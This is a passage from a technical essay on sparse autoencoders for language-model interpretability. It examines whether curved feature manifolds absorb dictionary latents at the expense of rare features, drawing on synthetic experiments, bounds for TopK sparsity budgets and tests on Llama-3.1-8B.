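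Those numbers don't carry over to SAEs, because an SAE isn't predicting a function on a cluster, but the form does. The geometric rate for tiling a sphere, $n^{-2/D}$, is the same expression with $c = 2$. If that rate is the right one for SAEs, $\beta$ is below $\alpha$ only when

$$D > \frac{2}{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, pathological scaling would require features with more than four intrinsic dimensions. Weekdays, years and colours need only one or two coordinates each, so tiling them would use up some latents, but the number of features discovered would still grow in proportion to dictionary size.

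Brill tested the allocation rule on simulated clusters, with a learner that predicts from the nearest training point. For $N = 500$, Brill compared 2,000 random ways of dividing the training points among clusters, varying how steeply the division favoured large clusters and where it cut off. Losses were lowest near the predicted division, and losses measured over 50 random datasets followed the predicted scaling curve. This confirms that the division is optimal, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would arrive at it, because Brill set the number of points for each cluster by hand.

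### One manifold among discrete features

A single manifold is enough to absorb most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with one manifold while all the other features were discrete. To see what happens, let the manifold be the most common feature, with frequency 1 and a loss of $n^{-\beta}$, and let discrete feature $i$ have frequency $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The SAE stops adding latents to the manifold when the next one would gain no more than the next discrete feature:

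$$\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = F^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

When the manifold takes nearly all the latents, $n$ is close to $N$, and so

$$F \approx \left(\frac{N^{1+\beta}}{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$ and 100 million latents, this gives 2.9 million features, close to the 3 million that Michaud and colleagues report. The other 97 million latents tile one manifold.

Putting this many latents on the manifold gives the SAE a lower training loss. Moving 90 million of them to the next 90 million discrete features would raise the loss on the manifold by 0.056, but those features are so rare that finding them would reduce the loss by less than 0.001. The training loss weights a feature by how often it occurs and how much of the activation vector it explains, whereas a researcher may want to find a feature precisely because it is rare.

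The result depends heavily on the shape of $L(n)$, and the measured slope of 0.05 understates how quickly the gains from tiling shrink. The table below, also an original calculation, uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 million latents throughout and changes only the manifold. The last two rows use $\lambda = 0.1$ and include the activity penalty that still applies to a discrete feature after the SAE has found it.

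| Loss on the manifold with n latents | Latents on the manifold | Discrete features found |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{-0.05}$, no floor | 97 million | 2.9 million |
| $0.0975 + 0.155\,n^{-0.3}$ | about 60 million | about 40 million |
| Circle: floor plus an excess that falls as $n^{-2}$ | about 9,000 | nearly 100 million |

The middle row is one plausible interpretation of the hypersphere experiments, with a sixth of the loss above the floor at 1,000 latents. One such feature would still take more than half of the dictionary, but the SAE would find about fourteen times as many discrete features as in the first row. The circle takes fewer than one latent in 10,000. That is nine thousand latents, far more than anyone needs to understand a circle, so a researcher who came across them would see plenty of tiling, but the SAE would miss almost no features because of it.

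### Where the assumptions fail

The model describes the best possible dictionary under idealized assumptions, and real SAEs violate nearly all of them. Some of these violations make crowding out less likely than the model predicts, while others would cause SAEs to miss rare features even if manifolds didn't exist.

**Training may not find the best dictionary.** In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 discrete features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Under the allocation model, every feature should get its own latent. When the features varied in frequency, from about one input in 16 to about three in a million, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained 71% of the variance, and the features they recovered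 were almost exclusively the most common ones.

If a wide SAE misses rare features, tiling is one possible cause, but the same thing happened in this experiment without any manifolds. Frequency isn't the whole explanation either. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK found only three. Imperfect training could also prevent tiling, because an SAE that settles early on a rough solution may never reach the finely tiled one. Such training failures therefore worsen the outlook for rare features but weaken the case that manifolds are the cause.

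**One latent can serve several features.** In synthetic mixtures of manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that when very few latents may fire at once, unrelated manifolds share many of them. Discrete features can share latents too. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created the 16,384-feature benchmark mentioned above, in which some features tend to occur together and others can occur only when a "parent" feature is present. They trained SAEs with fewer latents than the benchmark has features, because they think an SAE for a language model is always narrower than the model's set of features.

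When latents are scarce, an SAE can lower its error by blending several features that often occur together into one latent. The best SAE design in these tests identified features with an average F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of occurrences caught, and 1 is perfect). Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations held information that the SAEs failed to separate.

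Blending softens the trade-off in the allocation model, because a rare feature can get some coverage without a latent of its own. But it also means a feature can be only partly found. The calculations above assume a clean latent for each of the 7,500 or 2.9 million features they count as found. A real SAE of the same width probably has fewer clean latents, even if its latents at least partly represent more features. Latents that represent frequent combinations of features, as in Dorrell's wide limit, would use up still more of the dictionary.

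**Feature subspaces overlap.** Superposition breaks the third assumption. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 perpendicular circles, and a dictionary with millions of latents makes sense only if there are many more features than that. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, features that combine by addition should be perpendicular or, under superposition, nearly perpendicular, though this is sufficient and not strictly necessary.

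Small overlaps barely affect the sum over features if the errors on different features are unrelated and cancel on average. But if latents on common features point partly along a rare feature's direction, they can reconstruct some of it, so a latent dedicated to that feature reduces the error less. SAEs can also use overlaps to improve reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased overlap by putting the same features into fewer dimensions and tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select active latents one at a time to fit the remaining error. As overlap increased, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. Both effects would leave rare features with fewer latents than the model predicts.

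**Under TopK, all the features on an input compete for the same $k$ active latents.** If an input has 20 active circles and $k = 32$, rebuilding every circle from its axes takes up to 40 active latents, which exceeds $k$, while using one well-placed tile per circle takes only 20. Tiling therefore helps mainly when $k$ is tight, so $L_i$ depends on $k$ and on which other features are active.

The allocation model's exponent doesn't depend on $k$, but the one Gao and colleagues measured does. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives a reason why sparsity and shape interact. A combination of $k$ latents lies in a flat subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, so it misses a curved surface by an amount that grows with the curvature. Within a network, error fell more slowly with dictionary width in layers whose activations were more curved and had more intrinsic dimensions. This fits the idea that geometry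 determines how much extra latents help, but the geometric measures rise and fall together, so it's hard to say which one is responsible.

**Brill's formula undervalues the first latent on a new feature.** In the formula, the loss on a feature is 1 with no capacity, still 1 with one unit, and lower with more. The estimated gain from starting on a new manifold is therefore about $\beta p_i$, which comes from a small step along a shallow curve. At $\beta = 0.05$, that is a twentieth of the gain from a discrete feature of the same frequency. A real first latent should reduce the loss much more, because nothing yet represents the feature.

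Suppose that the first latent halves the loss and only the remaining half falls as $n^{-0.05}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and one million latents, the SAE would then find about 54,000 features instead of 7,500. The growth exponent stays at 0.7, so the share still tends to zero, but from a level seven times as high. (The simulation with one manifold doesn't have this problem, because its discrete features offer their full value at once.)

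**The loss on a manifold may stop falling.** Pathological scaling requires $L(n)$ to keep falling over the whole range of widths. The decline could end early if the feature is discrete, as weekdays seem to be, or if training noise hides the tiny gains. Most important, an SAE may reach its lowest loss with a small set of latents that serve as axes, two for each dimension of the feature. A circle would then use only four latents, however common it is. A dictionary of $N$ latents would find about $N/4$ circles, and common features would not crowd out rare ones.

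## The case that a small fixed set of latents is enough

After changing one aspect of the synthetic data, Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs used only two latents per dimension of the feature, or $2d_i$ in total.

### Shells instead of hollow spheres

The spheres that SAEs kept tiling were hollow. In a second experiment, Michaud and colleagues drew points from thick shells, at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. A point's distance from the centre represents the feature's intensity, or how strongly it is present, and its direction represents the feature's value.

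They trained the SAEs as before, with $\lambda = 0.1$, and used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Before applying the penalty, they multiplied each activation by the length of the latent's decoder vector. Otherwise an SAE could keep the penalty low by pairing tiny activations with very long decoder vectors.

On the shells, the loss of both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs fell quickly and then went flat at about $2d_i$ latents. Michaud and colleagues think the latents had probably become a set of axes, with a positive and a negative latent for each. In the allocation model, $\beta$ is then effectively infinite beyond about $2d_i$ latents, so an eight-dimensional feature takes about 16 latents however wide the dictionary is.

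Michaud and colleagues call this "probably the strongest argument" against pathological scaling, because they consider the shells more realistic than the hollow spheres. They write that manifolds may not be a problem for scaling at all if real features look like the shells. But the JumpReLU runs add little independent support, because their penalty again acts much like an L1 penalty.

### How much real features vary in intensity

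The argument depends on real features varying in intensity, and the evidence for that is thin. Michaud and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that the radius of the weekday ring varies between inputs, but this covers only one feature, which may be discrete.

Chris Olah gave a more general reason in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in a note prompted by the same work. He proposed that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. For a manifold, the second condition means that every point lies on a ray from zero, and the whole shape shrinks to zero as the feature fades. The vector's direction represents the feature's value, and its length represents the feature's intensity. A hollow sphere fits this definition poorly, because its feature could only be absent or present at exactly full strength.

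This is only a proposed definition, however, and Olah was "not at all confident" that it would last. It also doesn't establish how widely intensity varies in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi provide a hint. They trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 whose units are small groups of latents, and one group responded to days, months, years and seasons. Its five strongest responses in web text, all to weekday names, had lengths between 14.5 and 14.9, and their plot of the group's responses included everything longer than 0.1. The lengths could therefore vary a lot, but these figures don't show how much they vary for any one weekday.

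### Why the loss goes flat

The plateau is odd because the L1 objective still favours tiling on a shell. With ideal activations, a point twice as far from the centre requires twice as much activity on any dictionary, so finer tiling reduces activity by the same proportion at every distance. For a ring in a plane with all distances from 0.5 to 2 equally common, an original calculation puts the lowest possible loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ at about 0.154 with four latents on the axes and 0.1225 with unlimited latents. The reduction is 21%, compared with 20% on the hollow circle.

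Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem about adding a direction to a set of axes leads to the same conclusion. At $\lambda = 0.1$, even the innermost layer of the shell meets the theorem's condition for features of fewer than 100 dimensions. Dorrell's wide limit also remains one latent per ray, because a shell occupies the same rays as a hollow sphere.

The plateau must therefore come from the encoder or the training. Michaud and colleagues don't say which. The encoder looks like the better explanation, but this is an inference.

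A ReLU latent computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold. To fire on only a narrow arc of a circle, it needs a threshold so high that only points close to its own direction exceed it. But the weighted sum also grows with the length of the input, so a long vector can exceed the threshold even if it points well outside the arc, and a short one may fall below it even if it points in the latent's direction.

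The table shows how wide an arc one latent covers if its threshold is set for points at distance 1. At that distance, the latent fires on points out to its neighbours on either side, as the ideal code requires.

| Latents on the circle | Arc at distance 0.5 | Arc at distance 1 | Arc at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 8 | never fires | 90° | 139° |
| 24 | never fires | 30° | 122° |

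With 24 latents, a point at distance 2 activates about eight of them instead of two, and a point at distance 0.5 activates none. Lower thresholds would let points at distance 0.5 activate some latents, but would also widen the arcs at distance 2 to about 150° or 160°, close to the half circle that an axis covers. Only the four axes keep the same arcs at every distance, because their thresholds are zero.

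Suppose a threshold should make a latent fire in its own direction at every intensity but never in the directions of its two neighbours. This is possible only if the cosine of the angle between neighbours is smaller than the lowest intensity divided by the highest. If intensities range from 0.5 to 2, that ratio is 0.25, so neighbours must be at least 75.5° apart, and only four such directions fit on a circle.

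### Without thresholds, axes are the best dictionary

If thresholds are no use, we can go further and show that $2d_i$ latents are the best an SAE can do. This is again an original argument. It covers ReLU SAEs with all offsets at zero and data spread evenly over all directions in the feature's subspace. Such an SAE reconstructs

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, with length 1, and $w_j$ holds its encoder weights. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ is the average of $u$ and $|u|$, the reconstruction has a linear part and a part that is the same for $x$ and $-x$. The second part can't help, since $x$ and $-x$ need opposite reconstructions. For an exact reconstruction the linear part has to do all the work:

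$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j v_j\,(w_j \cdot x) = x \ \text{ for every } x, \quad\text{which requires}\quad \sum_j v_j \cdot w_j = 2d_i$$

Since each $v_j$ has length 1, the lengths of the $w_j$ must add up to at least $2d_i$. The average activity is proportional to this total, and two latents per axis already reach the minimum. A dictionary of a thousand latents can match that average activity but not go below it. An SAE also needs at least $2d_i$ latents, because the unhelpful part cancels only between latents whose encoder weights lie along the same line, so every line needs at least two. The axes are still the best choice when the SAE shrinks its activations, giving up some accuracy to reduce activity.

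So the loss went flat at exactly the number of latents this explanation predicts. The match doesn't prove the explanation, since the trained SAEs could have thresholds. Small thresholds help a little. On the ring described above, thresholds of $\lambda/2$ lower the loss of the axes by about 1%. Some mixture of larger thresholds might lower it further, but training didn't find one.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that thresholds handle intensity badly, in *Projecting Assumptions*. They point out that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent always fires on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. They trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and some farther out. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one, because any half-space that contained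 the inner cluster also included points from other clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, which activates each latent according to the distance between the input and a learned prototype. Its latents isolated both clusters perfectly, but the researchers warn that they can become too specialised, and in this test SpaDE split one cluster into two. An encoder that can isolate local patches therefore seems to do so, as we'd expect if the encoder is what limits ReLU SAEs.

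Training could still be part of the explanation. SAEs learned to tile the hollow spheres in the same number of steps, so the runs weren't too short for tiling in general, but tiling a shell may be harder to learn. One test would be to keep the shells but replace the one-step encoder with a solver that finds the best activations for each point. If the encoder is responsible, the loss should then keep falling beyond $2d_i$.

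### Where the protection might fail

On this explanation, how much a feature's intensity varies matters. A feature whose intensity hardly changes is close to a hollow sphere, so an SAE could still tile it. Finer tilings tolerate less variation. With 8 latents tuned to distance 1 from the origin, a point midway between two of them is no longer covered by any latent if its distance drops by about 24%. With 24 latents, a drop of about 3% is enough. Even modest variation might therefore stop SAEs from placing dozens of latents on a circle, though using a few more than four could still help.

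Michaud and colleagues leave open the case of manifolds with "ripples", citing Olah's note. Nearby points on a manifold are nearly parallel, which makes them hard to tell apart. Olah suspects that networks solve this by bending the manifold through more dimensions than its basic shape needs. If so, the variation beyond the first few principal components may be a necessary part of the feature, even though it looks like noise.

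Ripples in a manifold might still lead an SAE to tile it. A curve that winds through 20 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of only 1, but an SAE needs 40 latents to cover both directions of every axis. If the curve's points spread evenly over the directions of that space, rebuilding them from axes takes about 3.6 times the minimum activity, compared with 1.27 times for a circle. Covering the curve with local latents would avoid most of that extra activity. The bending also moves neighbouring values farther apart in angle, so thresholds can separate them over a wider range of intensities. Michaud and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason not to assume that results for smooth spheres hold for every manifold.

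### TopK has the ability to tile but less reason to

TopK SAEs select the latents with the largest weighted sums, rather than those whose sums pass a threshold. Ignoring the learned offsets, doubling an input's length doubles every sum and leaves the ranking unchanged. Hindupur and colleagues describe the resulting regions as pyramids with their tips at the origin. A TopK latent can therefore respond to the same arc of a circle at every intensity, which a ReLU latent can't. In their test with clusters in a plane, though, TopK latents made only limited use of this flexibility and scored rather poorly on both the inner and the outer clusters.

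Michaud and colleagues did not train TopK SAEs on the shells. Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs tiled a circle, but the circle's intensity varied only through 5% noise. It is still unknown whether TopK SAEs would also stop at $2d_i$ latents on a shell.

Tiling a feature does not lower a TopK SAE's loss as long as the budget covers the feature's axes. Dalili and Mahdavi's test also gave the SAE only one shape to represent, so surplus latents could tile it without leaving another feature out. In a real dictionary, those latents could lower the loss by representing another feature, and the best dictionary would use them for that.

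Tiling does lower the error when a feature gets fewer than $d_i$ active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi worked out how many latents an SAE needs in that case.

### How many latents a tight budget requires

Their bound concerns a feature of fixed length $t$ in a subspace of $d_i$ dimensions. An SAE may combine up to $k$ latents to rebuild each value, and no value may be off by more than $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is smaller than $d_i$, the number of latents the SAE needs is at least

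$$N \ \ge\ C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i-k)/k}$$

where $C$ depends on $d_i$, $k$ and how much of the sphere the feature occupies. If $k$ is at least $d_i$, a set of $d_i$ axes is enough and the error is zero. (A non-negative SAE needs $2d_i$ latents for this, but at most $d_i$ of them are active at once.)

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ latents span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, which cuts through the sphere. The points within $\varepsilon$ of this subspace form a band around the cut, and the band's share of the sphere shrinks in proportion to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d_i-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ latents has at most about $N^k$ such combinations, and their bands must together cover the whole feature. So $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d_i-k}$, which means $N$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d_i-k)/k}$.

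For a 16-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32,768 when $k = 1$ (exponent 15) but only doubles it when $k = 8$ (exponent 1). For $k = 8$, the bound is a poor guide to how many latents are actually needed. If the feature fills the whole sphere, the constant from the proof is about 0.31, so at an error of 10% the bound requires only four latents, fewer than the feature's 16 axes.

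The table, an original calculation, refines this count by using the exact size of each band on the full sphere and the exact number of combinations. Errors are given as fractions of the feature's length.

| Active latents allowed (k) | Latents needed for 50% error | Latents needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 143,000 | at least 5 quadrillion |
| 4 | at least 14 | at least 1,400 |
| 8 | at least 10 | at least 28 |
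| 16 | 16, with no error | 16, with no error |

With one active latent, no dictionary can tile a 16-dimensional feature accurately. With eight, it may be quite feasible, although a real SAE would need more latents than these minimum estimates. Rare features may be most at risk when the number of active latents is in between, because a few thousand extra latents still noticeably improve the reconstruction of a common feature. At $k = 1$, even a million latents would leave large errors on a 16-dimensional feature, and the SAE might do better to use them elsewhere.

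The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle in a plane meets this assumption, but a helix or a rippled curve does not, and needs far fewer tiles than the formula suggests because the tiles only have to follow the curve. Only high-dimensional features that vary in every direction need many tiles under a tight budget, and the known examples in language models, such as colours and years, have few dimensions.

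Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to activation vectors with noise and several active features. Here $k$ is the total number of active latents for the whole vector, and it must be smaller than the dimension of a single feature. Most language-model SAEs allow dozens of active latents, so few known features have close to enough dimensions to meet this condition. Active latents can still be scarce in practice, because all the active features share them.

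### What trained TopK SAEs do when the budget shrinks

Hindupur and colleagues tested budgets on five clusters of points in subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Each input came from one cluster, and the points varied in length as well as direction. TopK SAEs brought the error below 20% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, they did so from $k = 8$. None of them made up for a small budget by tiling. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs met the same standard on nearly all clusters, because they could activate more latents on inputs that needed them.

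Dalili and Mahdavi tested more closely how latents divide among features. They created 256 features, each with 1 to 16 dimensions, in a 768-dimensional space, and made each activation vector by adding four of them together, plus 1% noise. All features were equally common and had the same average squared length, but they don't specify how much the lengths varied. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on about 12 million of these vectors, with budgets of 64 and 32 active latents per vector.

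The experiment measured how much every latent contributed within each feature's subspace, then counted the latents that made up 90% of the total for that feature. The results are averages over three runs.

| Feature dimension | Latents per feature, k = 64 | Latents per feature, k = 32 | Variance explained, k = 64 | Variance explained, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
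| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

At $k = 64$, every feature has about $2d_i$ latents, the same number as on the shells. This matches the compact solution, now in SAEs that had to handle many features at once. But the dictionary had almost no latents left over for tiling. If the feature sizes were evenly spread, two latents per dimension for all 256 features would take about 4,200 latents, slightly more than the dictionary contains. The experiment shows that TopK can find the compact solution when latents are scarce, but not that it would do so in a much wider dictionary.

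The jump from 32 latents to 647 looks like extensive tiling. The budget of active latents explains why it happens at 16 dimensions. Four features with 16 dimensions each need exactly 64 active latents, so the larger budget is always enough. An average set of four features has about 33 dimensions, just over the smaller budget of 32, so the SAE cannot activate a latent for every dimension. Because all features have the same average squared length, a 16-dimensional feature spreads it over the most axes. Each of its latents therefore removes the least error, and these latents are the first to drop out of the top 32.

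Most of the 647 latents must contribute to several features, because the dictionary is too small for each feature to have that many of its own. Seven 16-dimensional features with 647 separate latents each would need more than the dictionary's 4,096, and there would be at least 16 such features if sizes were evenly spread. Many of the counted latents may belong mainly to other features and overlap slightly with this one, since a random direction in 768 dimensions has about 2% of its squared length in a given 16-dimensional subspace. Once the SAE stops representing a feature properly, these small overlaps make up a large part of what remains, and the count rises sharply.

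The drop in explained variance to 47% also looks more like a failure than a successful tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi note the poorer reconstruction and describe the contributions as spreading over more latents. The smaller features kept their compact sets of latents and lost almost no accuracy, so the large features suffered when the budget ran short. This is the opposite of the allocation model, in which common manifolds take latents away from other features.

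For TopK, then, $k$ is large enough if it is at least the combined dimensions of all the features active on one input. A $k$ of 64 is enough for 32 circles, or for four 16-dimensional features. In a real language model, both the number of active features and their dimensions are unknown.

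## The case that real dictionaries mix shared axes with local patches

In the experiments so far, an SAE either kept adding local latents to a manifold or settled on a small set of axes. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs trained on language models fall between these outcomes. An SAE that reconstructs activation vectors well has to preserve the shapes they form, but it spreads each shape over many partly redundant latents, so a researcher who inspects latents one at a time won't see the shape.

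### Capture, shattering and dilution

Compact capture means that one small, fixed set of latents handles the whole manifold. In Bhalla and colleagues' definition, an SAE captures a manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a set $S$ of at most $d_i$ latents with

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j(x)\, v_j\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. The same set has to work for every point, so its latents serve as axes and their activations as coordinates.

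An SAE with more than $d_i$ latents on a manifold doesn't have to use the same ones everywhere, which makes tiling possible. In shattering, each latent fires on its own patch and the patches barely overlap. The number of latents then depends on how large the manifold is, however few dimensions it needs. In dilution, a whole group of latents fires at each point, and the groups at nearby points overlap heavily. The total is often about ten times the feature dimension. On a circle, the three might look like this:

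| | Latents on the circle | Active at one point | What one active latent indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 4 | at most 2 | position along one axis |
| Shattering | 24 | 1 | that the point lies in a certain 15° arc |
| Dilution | 24 | about 8 | that the point lies in a certain 120° arc |

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives an example from Llama's temperature manifold. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one ordered scale.

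The first row of the table exceeds the definition's limit of $d_i = 2$ latents for a circle, because non-negative activations require two latents per axis. Michaud and colleagues' solution with $2d_i$ latents is as compact as a real SAE is likely to get, so it makes sense to count it as capture too. Whether the limit is $d_i$ or $2d_i$ affects the scores below.

### When the axes are sure to be used

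Bhalla and colleagues also prove a subspace recovery theorem, which gives conditions for capture. Suppose the dictionary already contains $d_i$ latents that span the manifold's subspace. Let $\mu$, the coherence, be the largest absolute cosine between any two latents in the dictionary. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2d_i - 1}$$

and the SAE reconstructs every point with a small error, then an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error of the same order. (They write the condition as $1/(2k-1)$, with $k$ for the dimension.)

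The idealised decoder keeps the trained dictionary but replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure picks the latent that best aligns with the input, refits the activations of all latents picked so far, and repeats on the part of the input not yet reconstructed.

The standard argument for the condition looks at the first pick. Write the point as a combination of the $d_i$ axes, and let $c$ be the size of its largest coefficient. The axis with that coefficient lines up with the point by at least $c\,(1 - (d_i - 1)\mu)$, because each of the other axes can cancel at most $c\mu$. A latent outside the set can line up by at most $c\,d_i\,\mu$. The procedure is therefore sure to pick an axis if

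$$1 - (d_i - 1)\mu > d_i\,\mu$$

which is the same as the condition above. The leftover still lies in the manifold's subspace, so the argument applies again to every later pick. To allow for small errors, Bhalla and colleagues use a more robust version: if two codes rebuild nearly the same point, the difference between them can contain only a little activity outside the axes.

The condition requires every pair of latents in the dictionary to be at least 70.5° apart for a circle and 84.8° apart for a six-dimensional feature, counting opposite directions as parallel. Such wide separation is plausible in a large space. By an original estimate, 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence just under 0.1, low enough for features of up to five dimensions.

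But the theorem assumes most of what is in dispute, namely that the dictionary contains the axes and has no near-parallel latents. If eight latents are instead spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The theorem doesn't show which kind of dictionary training produces.

The idealised decoder also allows negative activations, which an SAE does not. An SAE therefore needs at least three latents in the plane of a circle to surround its centre. Any three lines in a plane include two that meet at 60° or less, so their cosine is at least 0.5, above the limit of one third. Any dictionary that lets an SAE rebuild such a circle within its own plane therefore fails the condition.

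Some SAEs, such as Hindupur and colleagues' SpaDE, store points instead of directions. A stored point has to match a whole activation vector, including the contribution of every other manifold active on that input. With 24 directions for each of two circles, an SAE can represent all their combinations using 48 latents, whereas stored points at the same spacing would take 576. Bhalla and colleagues prove that stored points can't settle on either manifold separately if the other always contributes something, so they concentrate on SAEs that add directions together.

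### Forty-eight manifolds in 128 dimensions

To see when capture happens during training, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnuts), Möbius strips (bands with a half twist), Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed the 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds and a small amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million inputs, using nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25.

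They centred all the shapes and scaled them to the same average squared length so that no shape would dominate the error. As a side effect, the six circles, which had differed only in radius, became identical except for their position in the space, and so did the spheres. Both types therefore had a fixed intensity, like the hollow spheres that encouraged tiling in Michaud and colleagues' experiments.

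The main score, restricted $R^2$, measures how well a few latents can rebuild one manifold from a mixture:

1. Run the SAE on one million test inputs and record the activations.
2. Select the inputs on which the manifold is active, together with the exact vector $m$ that it contributed to each.
3. Choose the latent whose direction explains the most variance in these vectors, remove that direction from them, and repeat until there are $n$ latents.
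4. Set the activations of all other latents to zero.
5. Decode the remaining activations to get $\hat{m}$.
6. Compare $\hat{m}$ with $m$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat{m}\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the manifold's average contribution. A score near 1 with $n = d_i$ indicates compact capture.

The score peaked near $k = 4$ and fell on either side. At lower $k$, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and no coherent group of latents covered any one manifold. At higher $k$, a growing number of redundant latents fired at each point (dilution). The number of latents that represented each manifold and how widely each latent fired showed the same progression.

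The peak at $k = 4$ is odd, because it allows only one active latent per manifold. The manifolds need between one and four dimensions each, 2.6 on average, so rebuilding four of them from axes takes about 10.5 active latents. A separate analysis of which latents fire together found the cleanest groups at $k$ of about 8 to 16, which fits this estimate much better.

The score may be part of the reason. Suppose an SAE represents a circle perfectly with latents pointing right, left, up and down. Step 3 might choose "right" and then "up". Removing those two directions leaves nothing for "left" or "down" to explain, so the procedure doesn't favor them next. The score with two latents is 0.5, even though the full set of four represents the circle perfectly. Restricted $R^2$ therefore undervalues the most compact solution available to an SAE, and a curve that climbs slowly with $n$ doesn't always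 mean the manifold is diluted.

The dilution at high $k$ also has a simple cause. TopK does not penalize activity, so at $k = 25$ the SAE has more than twice the active latents it needs, and nothing pushes the extra ones to zero. Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs stayed compact with a similar surplus, perhaps because their dictionaries had no spare latents. The dictionary here does, since two latents per dimension for all 48 manifolds takes only 252 of its 512. If that explanation is right, dilution requires both a surplus of active latents and spare latents in the dictionary. A dictionary for a real language model may well have surplus active latents, but it is unlikely to have spare ones if many features are still missing from it.

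The benchmark is also less crowded than a real model. Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the manifolds' combined dimensions exceed those of the space. Their benchmark has no superposition by that criterion, because its 48 manifolds average 2.6 dimensions each and total 126, which just fits within the space.

### Latents on the manifolds in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained 25 SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of entries in the activation vector. The five types were ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, a variant trained so that smaller portions of the dictionary can reconstruct the input on their own. The SAEs had sparsity budgets of 64, 128 or 256, except for the L1 type, for which the researchers set the penalty instead. The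 main analysis covers the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

They tested these SAEs on the colour, temperature, age, year and weekday manifolds, and on others such as formality and sentence length. As they allowed more latents, the share of variance explained rose, then levelled off once the number of latents was well above the manifolds' dimensions. They conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

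This curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from the same selection procedure, so latents that point in opposite directions may enter late or not at all. A real model also has no exact contribution $m$ to compare with. Activation vectors for 199 different years differ in both the year and the tokens that spell it, and an SAE needs latents for both. Needing twice as many latents as the feature dimension would therefore be consistent with capture, but needing ten times as many, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as common in dilution, would be hard to explain this way.

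Better evidence comes from tuning curves, which plot a latent's activation against position on the manifold. On the years manifold, the ten most relevant latents of each SAE rose and fell smoothly over limited, overlapping ranges. Some latents carried information about the decade, and others fired on all years with the same final digit.

The decade latents are ordinary patches, but a latent that fires on 1947, 1957 and 1967 doesn't cover one region of time. If the helix of years makes one turn per decade, these years line up along one side of it, and the latent acts more like a shared axis. Alternatively, the digit latents may simply respond to the last token. Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the last token of "1967" is "7", and the researchers recorded the activation vector at that token.

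On the weekday manifold, latents tended to specialise in single days, and the borders between them depended on the type of SAE. TopK divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it along flat boundaries, as expected from Hindupur and colleagues' work. But if weekdays are seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found, one latent per day isn't tiling. Colour is a better test, and there too, latents responded to particular ranges of hue.

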